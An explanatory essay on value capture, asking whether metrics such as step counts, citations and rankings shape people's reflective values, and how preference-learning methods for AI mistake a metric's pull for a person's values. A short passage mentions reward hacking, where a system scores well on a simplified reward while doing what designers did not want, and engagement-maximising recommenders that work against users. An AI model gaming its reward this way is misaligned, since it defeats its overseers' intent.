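# Whether people's reflective values are already shaped by metrics

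## Value capture and reflective preferences

Value capture is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when people take a simple, ready-made measure of something they care about, such as a step count or a grade, and begin to let it guide their decisions. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, introduces the idea with a story about a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She had been looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They would not go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners on days when they were short of their step goal. Nguyen guesses that the couple never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but they had a running score only for steps.

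The story is second-hand, and John and Shelley may not have liked opera. But the pattern is easy to recognise. People join a social network to talk to friends and end up trying to raise their follower counts, or they enter graduate school for love of a subject and leave wanting publications in highly ranked journals. Step counts, follower counts and journal rankings are all metrics, which are simplified, usually numerical measures of success that are the same for everyone they apply to.

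Going by what people would want on reflection, instead of what they do from day to day, helps with value capture only if metrics haven't shaped that reflection too, and it isn't obvious that they haven't. Many accounts of what is good for people appeal to reflection in this way, as do some proposals for teaching human values to AI systems. Applied to John and Shelley, the appeal would be that they would have chosen differently if they had stopped to think.

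Nguyen has since presented the idea to a general audience in *The Score: How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game* (Penguin Press, January 2026), which Kirkus Reviews describes as a philosophical theory of games and what it means to win them. Most of the detail needed here is in the 2024 paper.

### Nguyen's definition

Nguyen says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or only half-formed, or is still developing such values.
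2. The agent is immersed in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit expression of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardized or numerical.
3. That expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in the relevant domain.

Under the first condition, a metric can replace a value that a person has already worked out, or it can let her skip working one out. For example, a student who arrives at university with no settled idea of a good education can adopt a high grade point average as her idea of one. This matters for any appeal to reflection, because she has no earlier view to return to.

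"Agent" includes groups. The members of a philosophy department may agree that they most want to foster curiosity, but then base their decisions on student evaluation scores because the scores are readily available.

The third condition matters most. For an outside expression of value to dominate, in Nguyen's sense, it must become the main source of reasons for action in some part of life, though that part can be small. When On the Media asked Nguyen, in *The Danger of Keeping Score*, whether people should stop buying the best-reviewed washing machine, he answered that everyone has to outsource some values, since nobody has time to work out what they care about in every purchase. He wants people to watch whether they are outsourcing something peripheral or central to their lives.

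Value capture can be voluntary under Nguyen's definition. People buy step counters because they hope the count will get them walking, and Nguyen still considers them captured if the step count becomes their main goal. He treats capture as a trade that is not always a mistake. People gain clear and convenient values but lose some of the fit between those values and their own circumstances.

### What the definition leaves out

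Many people use metrics every day without being captured by them. Nguyen's main example is his own hypothetical use of a Fitbit. He wants to be fit in a sense that is hard to put into words: feeling good in his body, managing complicated physical tasks with ease, and losing the clumsiness that comes from too many hours at a laptop. He can't assess all that during a busy day, so he aims for steps. After a few months, he asks himself whether he is happier and whether his body is working better. Depending on the answers, he carries on, gives up the device, or adds other goals. A controlled proxy is a metric that someone uses as a tool in this way and regularly checks against the richer value it serves.

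For those few months, an observer might not be able to tell Nguyen from John, because both walk a lot and look at their wrists. They differ in the review and in whether a bad result would change anything.

The definition also leaves out people who treat a metric as one piece of information among others. A would-be immigration lawyer may look up law school rankings, because a degree from a prestigious school will bring influence, and still turn down the top school for one that teaches the activist work she wants to do. In *The Score*, an interview on the podcast 99% Invisible, Nguyen makes the same distinction with subscribers. One person's goal in life is to have the most subscribers, while another needs subscribers in order to communicate and is willing to give some of them up for other things. Both will mention subscribers if asked about their plans, so the mention alone is weak evidence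 of value capture.

Nguyen also excludes a third group, people who get a value from someone else and then make it their own. A friend taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz improvisation. He began with her way of listening and developed a different one over the years, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if he hadn't. This exclusion answers the objection that everyone is captured because all values come from outside. Nguyen accepts that people get most of their values from parents, friends and communities, but he objects when people adopt a value and never adapt it. Metrics are easily adopted this way. A Fitbit's owner, for example, has no say in what the device counts as a step.

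The limits of this exclusion are slightly unclear. For example, a walker might decide that the usual target of ten thousand steps is silly and settle on seven thousand. She has adapted the metric in a way, but she still counts only steps as success. On Nguyen's wording, she has probably not adapted it enough, because he wants people to tailor their account of what is worth achieving, and lowering the target does not change that account.

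Nguyen uses the term "value swamping" for a phenomenon closely related to value capture, in which people help to write the simplified value themselves. He gives a lightly fictionalized example from his own university. The humanities departments, under budget pressure, met to agree on goals. After long discussion they settled on 5 percent more faculty positions and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color among the faculty. Nguyen would also have liked to push for creative work and a wider spread of intellectual interests, but the group found no way for its changing representatives to track these over the years. The professors chose the metrics themselves through deliberation. They settled on metrics because a large group needs targets that all its members can interpret in the same way. This suggests that people can think carefully and still adopt numerical targets, at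 least when they have to do the thinking together.

### Wholesale and application capture

Value capture can occur at two places in a person's thinking, and what reflection is likely to find depends a good deal on where it occurs.

An academic might enter her field because she wants to understand how cells divide. Fifteen years later, a friend asks what she wants out of her work, and she says she wants to be highly cited. Nguyen uses the term "wholesale capture" for cases like this, where a person's own description of what she values has changed to match the metric.

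Now suppose she sincerely gives her friend the same answer she would have given at twenty-five, that she wants to understand how cells divide. But she judges last year's paper by its citations and the journal's ranking, and her career by her total citations and her university's standing. She then writes more papers like the ones that scored well. This is application capture. She still describes her value the same way, but she uses metrics to judge whether she has achieved it.

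Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common as wholesale capture. Its frequency would be hard to measure, because an academic with application capture sounds exactly like a colleague unaffected by metrics.

The academic also resembles someone with a controlled proxy, who likewise talks about understanding and consults citations from day to day. Nguyen answers that the user of a controlled proxy regularly returns to the richer value and asks whether the proxy still serves it. That seems right, but the check has to use something other than the metric. She could ask whether she can now explain results that used to puzzle her, or whether her predictions hold up in the laboratory. If she asks once a year whether chasing citations has brought her understanding, and answers by looking at her citations, the review can have only one result.

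People also drift from using a metric as a "controlled proxy" into "capture". Nguyen reports that many people have told him they put on a Fitbit for health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten about that larger goal. So the two terms describe how someone is using a metric at a given time.

Nguyen's own career shows that a real case can be hard to classify. In an interview excerpted in Daily Nous's *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he went into philosophy because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life and why things are beautiful. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank their journals and departments. He became obsessed with moving up the rankings and started writing technical papers that bored him. He told 99% Invisible that nobody instructed him to care about the rankings. Everyone around him talked in those terms, and he came to think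 both that his goal was to publish in the top journals and that publishing there was what success in philosophy meant. The first thought sounds like wholesale capture and the second more like application capture, and he seems to have had both at once. He was miserable enough to consider leaving the profession before he changed course.

### Incentives and Goodhart's law

A person can work hard to improve a metric without valuing it. If a company pays its sales staff for each call, they will make calls, but most will stop when the payments stop. The payments changed their incentives without changing their values. Nguyen makes this distinction in discussing law school rankings. Administrators had to attend to their school's rank regardless of their own values, while many applicants came to care about the rank itself.

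One rough test for value capture is whether people keep chasing a metric when the reward is removed. Nguyen's best case comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index published it with a long report explaining that quality of life has many dimensions and that the ranking grossly oversimplifies them. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it. Nguyen concludes that the index captured whole cultures of government. One could object, with some force, that a minister who announces a rise of ten places has been rewarded. Nearly every metric, including step counts, can bring praise and prestige, so in practice the reward is seldom entirely absent.

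Value capture also differs from Goodhart's law, which in its usual form says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Nguyen gives an example from American policing, which he says he learned from the television series *The Wire*. Officials began to judge police districts by the share of cases they closed. Officers found that they could raise the figure by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, since an officer opens and closes a speeding case at the same time. As the figure rose, the public could learn less and less from it about policing. Officers could do all this without thinking that the purpose of policing is to close cases.

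In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth treats value capture, Goodhart's law and reward hacking as related problems. Reward hacking is the machine-learning version, in which a system earns a high score from a simplified reward function by doing something its designers did not want. Neth uses a mathematical model that makes the difference between value capture and Goodhart's law easy to see. In the model, a "true utility function" scores how good a state of the world is based on everything relevant, while a "proxy utility function" scores it on only some of the features.

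In Neth's simplest example, the world has two good features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so only combinations with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 are possible. The best available world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so suppose someone maximizes happiness alone. They end up with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If they started with 3 of each, their total utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25, even though happiness, the score they chose, rose the whole way. Neth notes that the result depends on the starting point. If they started with 2 of each, a total of 4, the same policy leaves them slightly better off.

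In all of this, the true utility function stays the same. The person who maximized happiness alone still cares about beauty, so by their own standard they have lost something. Value capture changes that standard. Once the person cares only about *x*, the move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) is an improvement by their new standard, and they have no reason to regret it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Value capture*, makes this point with the forum's karma score, which rises as readers vote for what someone has written. A writer may want to produce good posts and use karma as a convenient but flawed measure of success, in which case Goodhart's law applies. Or the writer may come to want karma for its own sake. The post notes that if the writer really does value karma, it is not immediately clear why pursuing it should be worse for them than pursuing good writing. Nguyen's answer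 is that a standardized value tends to suit the particular person badly. Many people would first answer that the writer would not want karma if they thought about it properly. That answer depends on what the writer would want on reflection, so we need to be exact about what "on reflection" means.

### Revealed, reflective and idealized preferences

In work on AI, "preference" often stands in for "value". *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of papers on making AI systems act in line with human values, found that most of the papers did not define values, yet 90% treated them as measurable, most often by finding out what people prefer. Finding out what people prefer could mean at least three different things.

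Suppose a woman who wears a step counter can spend Thursday evening either having dinner with an old friend or taking a long walk that would keep up her streak of ten-thousand-step days, and she chooses the walk.

Her revealed preference, the one an observer would infer from her choice, is for the walk. That inference can be wrong. Value capture could explain her choice, but so could a wish to avoid the friend, a bonus her employer pays for steps, or simply a liking for evening walks.

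On Sunday she thinks the matter over and concludes that she would rather have gone to dinner. That is her reflective preference, the one she actually holds that Sunday after considering the question. She could have concluded otherwise, since some people who think hard about a broken streak decide that they were right to protect it. Her preference is also distinct from what she says. If the friend is at the table when someone asks, she will say "dinner" whatever she thinks, and a researcher can infer her preference only from her statement and similar evidence.

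Her idealized preference is the one she would have under specified better conditions, such as full information. Suppose that, unknown to her, the last two thousand steps of the day do nothing for her health and the friend is about to move abroad. If she would choose dinner on learning these things, then dinner is her idealized preference, even if she never learns them and keeps choosing the walk. Nobody can observe this preference directly, so any claim about it needs an argument.

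Whether the woman would still want to walk those last two thousand steps on reflection depends largely on the conditions set for that reflection. If she walks for her health, the facts about those steps will probably change her mind. If she has come to want the unbroken streak for its own sake, facts about health are irrelevant, and she may keep the preference under full information. If she must also have lived for a month without the counter, the wish may fade, or she may spend the month missing it. Whoever chooses the conditions settles part of the answer in advance, and two philosophers who both say "what she would want on reflection" may be imagining her under quite different conditions.

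The phrase also blurs the line between reflective preferences and idealized ones. Survey researchers can learn something about reflective preferences by asking people about their considered goals in life. A philosopher who argues that a fully informed person would drop her interest in streaks is making a claim about idealized preferences. Finding that many people want long streaks would not refute this claim, and even a good argument for it would not show that anyone has stopped wanting them.

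### Two questions about reflection

An aim is metric-shaped if its content, or the test for whether someone has achieved it, comes from a metric. Examples are a higher rank and a longer streak. Whether reflection escapes the influence of metrics is therefore two questions, and the answer to one can be reassuring while the answer to the other is worrying.

One question about wholesale capture is whether metric-shaped aims appear in what people say they want after thinking about it. This is fairly easy to investigate because researchers can ask them. A person who says "I want more subscribers" may need them for something else, as in Nguyen's example, so researchers would have to ask a follow-up question to find out whether she would trade them away. Still, if people thought hard about their lives and kept answering with ranks and totals, that would be strong evidence against the idea that reflection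 removes metric-shaped aims.

Even if nearly everyone, on reflection, names health, friendship and understanding rather than metrics, metrics may still settle how people apply those words. A list of life goals can't show whether this application capture has happened. An academic who says she values understanding but judges it by her citations would appear free of metrics in any such survey. To detect their influence, a researcher would have to ask how she can tell when she has understood something, or watch what she looks at in the week after a paper appears. A research assistant or AI system acting on her behalf would face the same difficulty. They can't tell from her stated value which of two projects she should take on next, and if they ask her to pick the better one, she may pick the one that will collect more citations.

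A person who knows about this problem can still fall into it. Nguyen told 99% Invisible that, after about five years of work on the subject, he was watching his nine-year-old son one day and thought he ought to reduce the boy's screen time. Screen time is a poor metric. Nguyen's own figure had once shot up in a week when he was reading two translations of Kant on his iPad. His son's screen time included some very silly videos, but also histories of the two world wars and elaborate buildings in *Minecraft* with working logic gates. If someone had asked Nguyen that day what he wanted for his son, he would presumably not have answered in minutes, yet he used minutes to judge whether the boy was spending his time well. Looking at what his son was actually doing on the screen helped him notice this.

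## How learning from behaviour picks up the metric

Preference learning means fitting a model of what people want to their choices, ratings or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. A video site does this with records of what people watch and for how long, and a company training a chatbot does it by asking people which of two answers they prefer. If a metric such as a step count has already changed what someone does, it has also changed the data, and the standard method does not correct for that.

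### From choices to a reward function

To learn from a person's choices among several options, a program starts with a proposed reward function, which gives each option a number for how good it is for that person. A choice rule turns these numbers into probabilities, usually by assuming that people choose better options more often, though not every time. The program calculates how probable the person's actual choices would be under the proposed numbers, and adjusts the numbers to make those choices as probable as it can. A system can then recommend whichever option scores highest.

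The most common choice rule in this work, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is "Boltzmann rationality". The probability of choosing an option is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its expected utility. For a choice between a walk and a dinner, this gives the logistic rule:

P(walk) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × [U(walk) − U(dinner)]))

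U(walk) and U(dinner) are the utilities of the two options, and *e* is about 2.718. The sensitivity parameter, β, sets how closely choices follow utilities. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always picking the option with the higher utility. Only the gap between the utilities matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the probability of either choice.

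Researchers use this rule in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a series of actions, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the rule treats people's mistakes as random. A consistent bias doesn't cancel out over many choices the way random mistakes tend to.

### Steps or dinner

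The woman who walks on Thursday evening for the sake of her step count, instead of having dinner with her friend, shows what the rule can miss. Here are two possible explanations of her choice, with β set to 1:

- **Hypothesis A:** Walking is worth 1 to her and dinner is worth 0.
- **Hypothesis B:** Walking is worth 1 and dinner is worth 3, but the visible count adds 3 to the pull of walking.

Under A, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. Under B, walking has a total pull of 4 against 3 for dinner, so the gap is again 1. Either way, the chance that she walks is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

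Watching her for a hundred Thursdays would not show which hypothesis is right, because both predict about 73 walks. An assistant that plans her evenings should leave the walk alone under A but get her to the restaurant under B, where she loses 2 units of what she cares about with each walk. A program that uses the logistic rule alone in effect assumes A, since the formula has no term for a pull that isn't a value. It will treat her as someone who would rather walk than see her friend, and may suggest walks even on days when she has left the counter at home.

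### Values and errors

The difficulty extends beyond step counters. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain behaviour using a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into action and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour regardless. So an observer who sees only behaviour could not rule out any account of the woman's values, even if the observer could predict everything she will ever do.

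Whatever a system does on her behalf, it falls short when judged by some reward function that is consistent with everything she has done. The shortfall is at least half the largest one possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity, which scientists use to choose among the endless theories that fit their data, fails here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Some absurd explanations add almost nothing to that minimum. In one, the woman wants nothing at all and just does what she does. In another, she always wants exactly what she is doing and never makes a mistake. In a third, she always wants the opposite and gets it wrong every time.

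Favouring simpler explanations doesn't even separate a sensible set of values from its opposite, because reversing both the values and the planner takes only a few extra characters. Under the logistic rule, for example, if dinner is worth 1 to the woman, walking is worth 0, and β is −1, so that she tends to pick the worse option, she again walks 73% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with mostly qualitative support, that the explanations people would find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation for each person, which adds to its length. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is plausible, but it depends on measuring complexity in a sensible programming language, and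 there is no settled account of what makes a language sensible.

In the steps example, a preference for simplicity would do harm if B is true. Hypothesis A needs two numbers and B needs three, so the preference would favour A, which counts the metric's pull as part of the woman's values.

People nevertheless judge each other's values and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value, or what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could learn from observation alone. Everyone assumes that the woman is not trying to ruin her own evenings, but they did not learn this from her step data.

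### What later work has added

Practical systems assume one particular planner, and much of the later work examines how much can go wrong when that assumption is slightly off. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be entirely correct, and work out which departures from the standard models lead to faulty inferences. In the earlier work they review, researchers who tried to learn people's biases from data ran into serious practical difficulties, but others found that more accurate models of behaviour reduced the errors in the inferred rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise concludes that methods using only behaviour inevitably rely on strong assumptions about how rewards produce it.

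Some ambiguity remains even if the person is rational and the observer knows how she plans. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the version of this problem that economists study. A researcher can add a bonus for reaching any state and subtract it when the person leaves, and with the right discounting her behaviour will be the same. For instance, nobody could detect from the woman's behaviour a bonus for completing her step count that she loses at midnight. Economists narrow the possibilities by fixing some of the rewards in advance or by comparing people who plan over different lengths of time.

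A better assumption can help. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only through a building that she doesn't know is unlocked, so she gets her coffee at the fast food restaurant. In simulated mazes built on this idea, a program that assumed the walker knew the whole map wrongly concluded, with confidence, that she preferred the place she visited most. A program that also considered what she might not have noticed got her preference right, although she had reached her favourite in only one of three mazes. When 100 people saw the same routes, their judgments were much closer to the second program's.

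Something similar might work for the woman with the counter if she is mistaken about the health benefits of her last steps, but not if she wants the count for its own sake.

The most direct recent result is in *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026). In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how each turns out, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose one pastime goes well 80% of the time and another 40%, but the user registers only half of her good experiences. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose pastimes go well 40% and 20% of the time, provided both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. The observer can't tell the two users apart, however long he watches.

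The observer can sometimes learn more by intervening. A user with confirmation bias discounts bad experiences with an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up, while the biased user will probably keep choosing it. Whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias is an open question. But the test doesn't help identify the user who misses half her good experiences, because she registers every failure as clearly as an unbiased user does.

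With the step counter, the obvious intervention is to hide it for a few weeks. Under hypothesis A, the woman would still walk 73% of the time. Under B, the count's pull would disappear, leaving walking at 1 and dinner at 3, and she would walk about 12% of the time. So the experiment would separate A from B. Now consider a third possibility, wholesale capture:

- **Hypothesis C:** Walking is worth 1 and dinner is worth 3, and a completed count is worth 3 to her in its own right.

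| Hypothesis | Chance of walking, counter visible | Chance of walking, counter hidden | Better evening for her, counter visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she likes walking | 73% | 73% | The walk |
| B: the count is a distraction | 73% | 12% | Dinner |
| C: she values the count | 73% | 12% | The walk |

B and C predict the same behaviour as each other, both with and without the counter. Someone has to decide whether the count's influence on her is an error or one of her values, and that decision is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. This seems to be the hardest part of value capture for AI systems that learn from people, because even a well-designed experiment cannot settle it.

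One could also ask her, as some AI systems that look for considered preferences do. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same record of behaviour but call for different actions, any procedure based on the record must fail at least half the time in one of them. A longer record doesn't help. The paper adds that learning someone's preferences is still possible, for example through direct and reliable declarations. But her answer may not be reliable, since a woman who has come to value her count will presumably say so, and one who has forgotten why she bought the device may say the same.

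Application capture can mislead a learner in a different way. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of named values. Their program uses demonstrations and pairwise comparisons to learn how well each option serves each value and how much weight each person gives to each value. They tested it in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Suppose someone tried it on academics, with "understanding" as one of the values. If the academics judged which of two papers showed more understanding by looking at citations, the program would learn that understanding means citations. It might then correctly report that academics care a great deal about understanding.

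### Users who disagree with themselves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model on the popular assumption that people have both impulses and considered preferences, and that the considered preferences are what they really want. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host will take it away.

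In the model, a user looks through a series of items on a platform, such as posts or videos. Her considered self, "system 2", gets an average value *v* from each item while she is still interested, and gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item she still wants more with probability *q*. Her impulsive self, "system 1", is caught by each item with probability *p*, and then she goes straight on to the next one whether or not system 2 wants it. If she visits the platform at all, then on average:

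Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items she wants and the second covers the extra items she looks at on impulse. Let *v* be 3 and *W* be 1. With *q* = 2/3 and *p* = 1/2, on average she wants three items and stays for one more, for a utility of 5. With *q* = 1/2 and *p* = 2/3, on average she wants two and stays for two more, for a utility of 2. Sessions average four items in both cases. Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the probability of any given session length, so a platform that records only session lengths can't tell which user it has.

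If the platform makes its items harder to resist, the second user's sessions get longer. When *p* reaches 0.8, they average six items and her utility is zero. If *p* rises any further, she stops visiting altogether, after a long period in which the data looked excellent. The platform only wants to make users happy, and its mistake is to treat longer sessions as evidence of happiness. But Kleinberg and colleagues don't think engagement is always misleading. If no item is very hard to resist and all are about equally valuable, maximizing session length comes close to maximizing utility.

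Recommender systems still usually optimize for clicks, viewing time or likes, according to *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which proposes a way to infer the motives behind each person's behaviour. These signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), so algorithms learn people's reactive behaviour more than their reflective behaviour.

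The remedies that Kleinberg and colleagues suggest mostly give system 2 more influence. A platform could ask users how they feel about the session they just had, or how much time they had wanted to spend. It could also insert breaks, which give users a chance to reflect and leave, or measure how often people choose to come back.

Users could also try to correct the algorithm themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers someone who wants calm music while working but gets drawn in by a favourite singer. If the singer's songs keep him listening twice as long, he has to turn them down more than half the time before the algorithm would do better to play calm music. He loses some enjoyment each time he refuses, so this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click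 to show disinterest, makes it considerably easier.

Reflection looks like the remedy in these models because of their assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. All errors then come from impulse, and anything that gives people time to think should bring the data closer to their values. This is also a normative assumption, and a reasonable one for potato chips and autoplaying videos. Hypothesis B applies the same idea to the step counter.

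The model fits John and Shelley, the couple with the Fitbits, less well. Cancelling dinner to make up steps takes a phone call and some planning, which sounds more like system 2 than like reaching for another chip. If system 2 wants the steps, the walker will report being satisfied in a survey after the walk, and a break will give the walker time to check the count. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat users as static, and leave it to later work to model how people adapt to what they consume. So their model can describe a philosopher who checks journal rankings when he would rather be reading, but not one whose considered goals changed in graduate school, as Nguyen's did.

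## The view that reflection removes metric-shaped aims

A philosopher whose considered goals changed in graduate school may have reflected on them poorly. He may have had false beliefs about what the journal rankings measure, never tried working without them, or spent all his time with people who talked about little else. Several writers have described kinds of reflection that would correct such problems. They were not writing about metrics, but together they make a good case that people would give up many metric-shaped aims if they thought about them carefully.

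### Brandt's test

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for whether a desire is rational. The person who has the desire repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at the moments when they matter. The desire is irrational if it would fade under this process, and rational otherwise. Brandt called the process "cognitive psychotherapy", though a person can do it without a therapist.

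Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that Brandt wanted to define "good" as what it is rational to desire. The facts to consider include the accepted science of the day, anything that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. Brandt ruled out other influences, which Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, lists as another person's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Any of these could bring in somebody else's values along with the facts.

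Brandt's test is well suited to metrics because it excludes prestige and the word "best", which give rankings much of their appeal.

Facts can change a desire for something as a means. A student who wants a prestigious degree only to impress employers will lose interest if she learns that employers don't care. But Brandt was concerned with intrinsic desires, the ones people would still have if they set aside the consequences. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter critical of his theory, describes the procedure as an attempt to retrain associations formed in childhood. For example, a boy whose parents always smile when they mention a famous university may come to want to go there without being able to say why. If he later pictures the place repeatedly and in detail, and finds little that he likes, the association may weaken.

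An applicant's wish to attend the top-ranked law school could be any of the four kinds of mistaken desire Brandt described. Nguyen supplies some of the facts she would need, drawing on a study of the *US News and World Report* rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine ranked law schools, applicants had to find out what each school was for. Some schools specialized in academic research, others in corporate law or in serving poor communities nearby, and choosing among them often made applicants think about what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants chose largely by rank.

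The applicant's wish may rest on a false belief, such as that the rankings measure how well each school teaches. A school's position depends mostly on the grades and test scores of the students it admits and the employment rate of its graduates. If she keeps this in mind whenever she looks at the list, she will see that a school can rise by admitting people with higher scores, without teaching anyone better.

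The applicant may also have picked up the wish from the approval of people around her. She may have heard relatives praise the top school for years without ever sitting in on a class. Brandt's theory treats a dislike of low-prestige jobs the same way, since some of those jobs may be quite satisfying. To follow Brandt's procedure, the applicant would imagine an ordinary day at the top school, including the reading, the lectures and the people she would eat lunch with. She would then imagine a day at a lower-ranked school where students help with real immigration cases.

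Another of Brandt's categories is desires that people generalize from an untypical example, as someone bitten once may fear all dogs. The applicant's picture of the top school may come entirely from one happy and eminent aunt who went there. Brandt's last category is desires that early deprivation has exaggerated. Someone whose parents neglected her may crave recognition for the rest of her life, and admission to the top school is a very clear form of it.

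The procedure seems to work best on desires that come from false beliefs or second-hand approval, and less well on those that come from deprivation. A person can know that a poor childhood made her want money and still want it. Brandt conceded that people learn some desires so firmly when young that nothing will extinguish them, and that these desires are rational by his definition. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then pass the test, as would an alcoholic who has already lost his family, job and friends. An applicant who has wanted to attend the number one school since she was six might also pass. For Brandt, that would mean only that her desire is not irrational to have, but reflection would not have removed it.

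We also can't be sure how much facts alone would achieve. Brandt relied on research into psychotherapy, but Sennett points out that many of the therapies combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis, which Brandt's procedure excludes. Experiments can partly answer whether reflection weakens people's desires for money and status, and psychologists have run some.

Application capture raises a different difficulty, as when an academic says she values understanding but judges it by her citations. Brandt's procedure admits facts about her citations because anyone can look them up. Her sense that she finally sees why a result holds is much harder to support with public evidence. Learning that citations are a poor guide to understanding would help, but she might still have little else to judge her work by.

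### An informed adviser

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, used full information slightly differently in his 1986 paper "Moral Realism". He imagined a version of a person who knows everything about her body, mind, history and circumstances, and who can imagine any alternative clearly. This informed self considers what she would want her actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

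The informed self of the woman with the step counter would presumably want her to go to dinner with her friend. But that informed self would also know how the woman behaves without a target. If the woman would give up walking once she stopped caring about her streak, her informed self might prefer her to keep caring about it, at least on evenings when nobody has invited her out. So a fully informed person could have no interest in streaks and still recommend that interest to someone with less willpower.

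Nobody can consult a fully informed self, but Railton thought that experience could push people's wants toward what that self would want for them. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids several times and feels better each time, he may start to want them whenever he is ill, even if he knows nothing about dehydration.

A walker could learn in this way too. One evening a friend turns up unannounced, the walker misses her step target, and they have a lovely time. After a few such evenings, she may want company more and steps less. But this depends on luck, because a walker who never misses her target will never find out what she would have enjoyed instead. She also gets the satisfaction of a completed count the same day, while a neglected friendship may take years to fail, much longer than Lonnie's stomach takes to settle.

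### Trying out an aim

In Railton's account, a person's wants can improve without her noticing why. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes a more active process, what he calls "practical induction", in which she tries out an aim and treats her feelings as evidence about whether it suits her.

Millgram is interested in the specific aims that people live by, such as running a faster marathon or playing with the conventions of a film genre. As Nguyen reports his view, people often take these aims from a profession, and they don't derive them from a general idea of happiness. A new teacher at a Montessori school, for example, might adopt the aim of helping very young children to become independent. She has a reason to keep the aim if she finds herself absorbed in the work and savouring its details, and a reason to change it if she is bored and listless.

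Nguyen gives an example of a metric from his own life. Climbers share a scale for how difficult a climb is, and most beginners try to work their way up it. Nguyen tried too, but he couldn't progress. He felt inadequate and spent his climbing days miserable, exhausted, and full of dread. So he changed his aim to finding the most elegant and interesting climbs and doing them as delicately and with as much control as he could. He became more aware of how he was moving, and his trips left him restored and happy.

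This is good evidence that people can escape a metric by paying attention to how their lives are going. Nguyen did not need to learn anything new about the scale, which may have measured the difficulty of each climb accurately. He also began to judge his success by the quality of his movement instead of the grade of the climb, so the example offers some hope for people with application capture.

It is one example, though, and Nguyen says that other climbers flourish while trying to advance up the scale. Practical induction would give them reason to carry on. A climber who is miserable because he feels inadequate when stuck on a grade may also well conclude that he should train harder, especially if he already judges his climbing by grades. It probably helped that Nguyen had tried several sports and found different rewards in them, such as the calm of long-distance running and the brutal focus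 of deadlifting.

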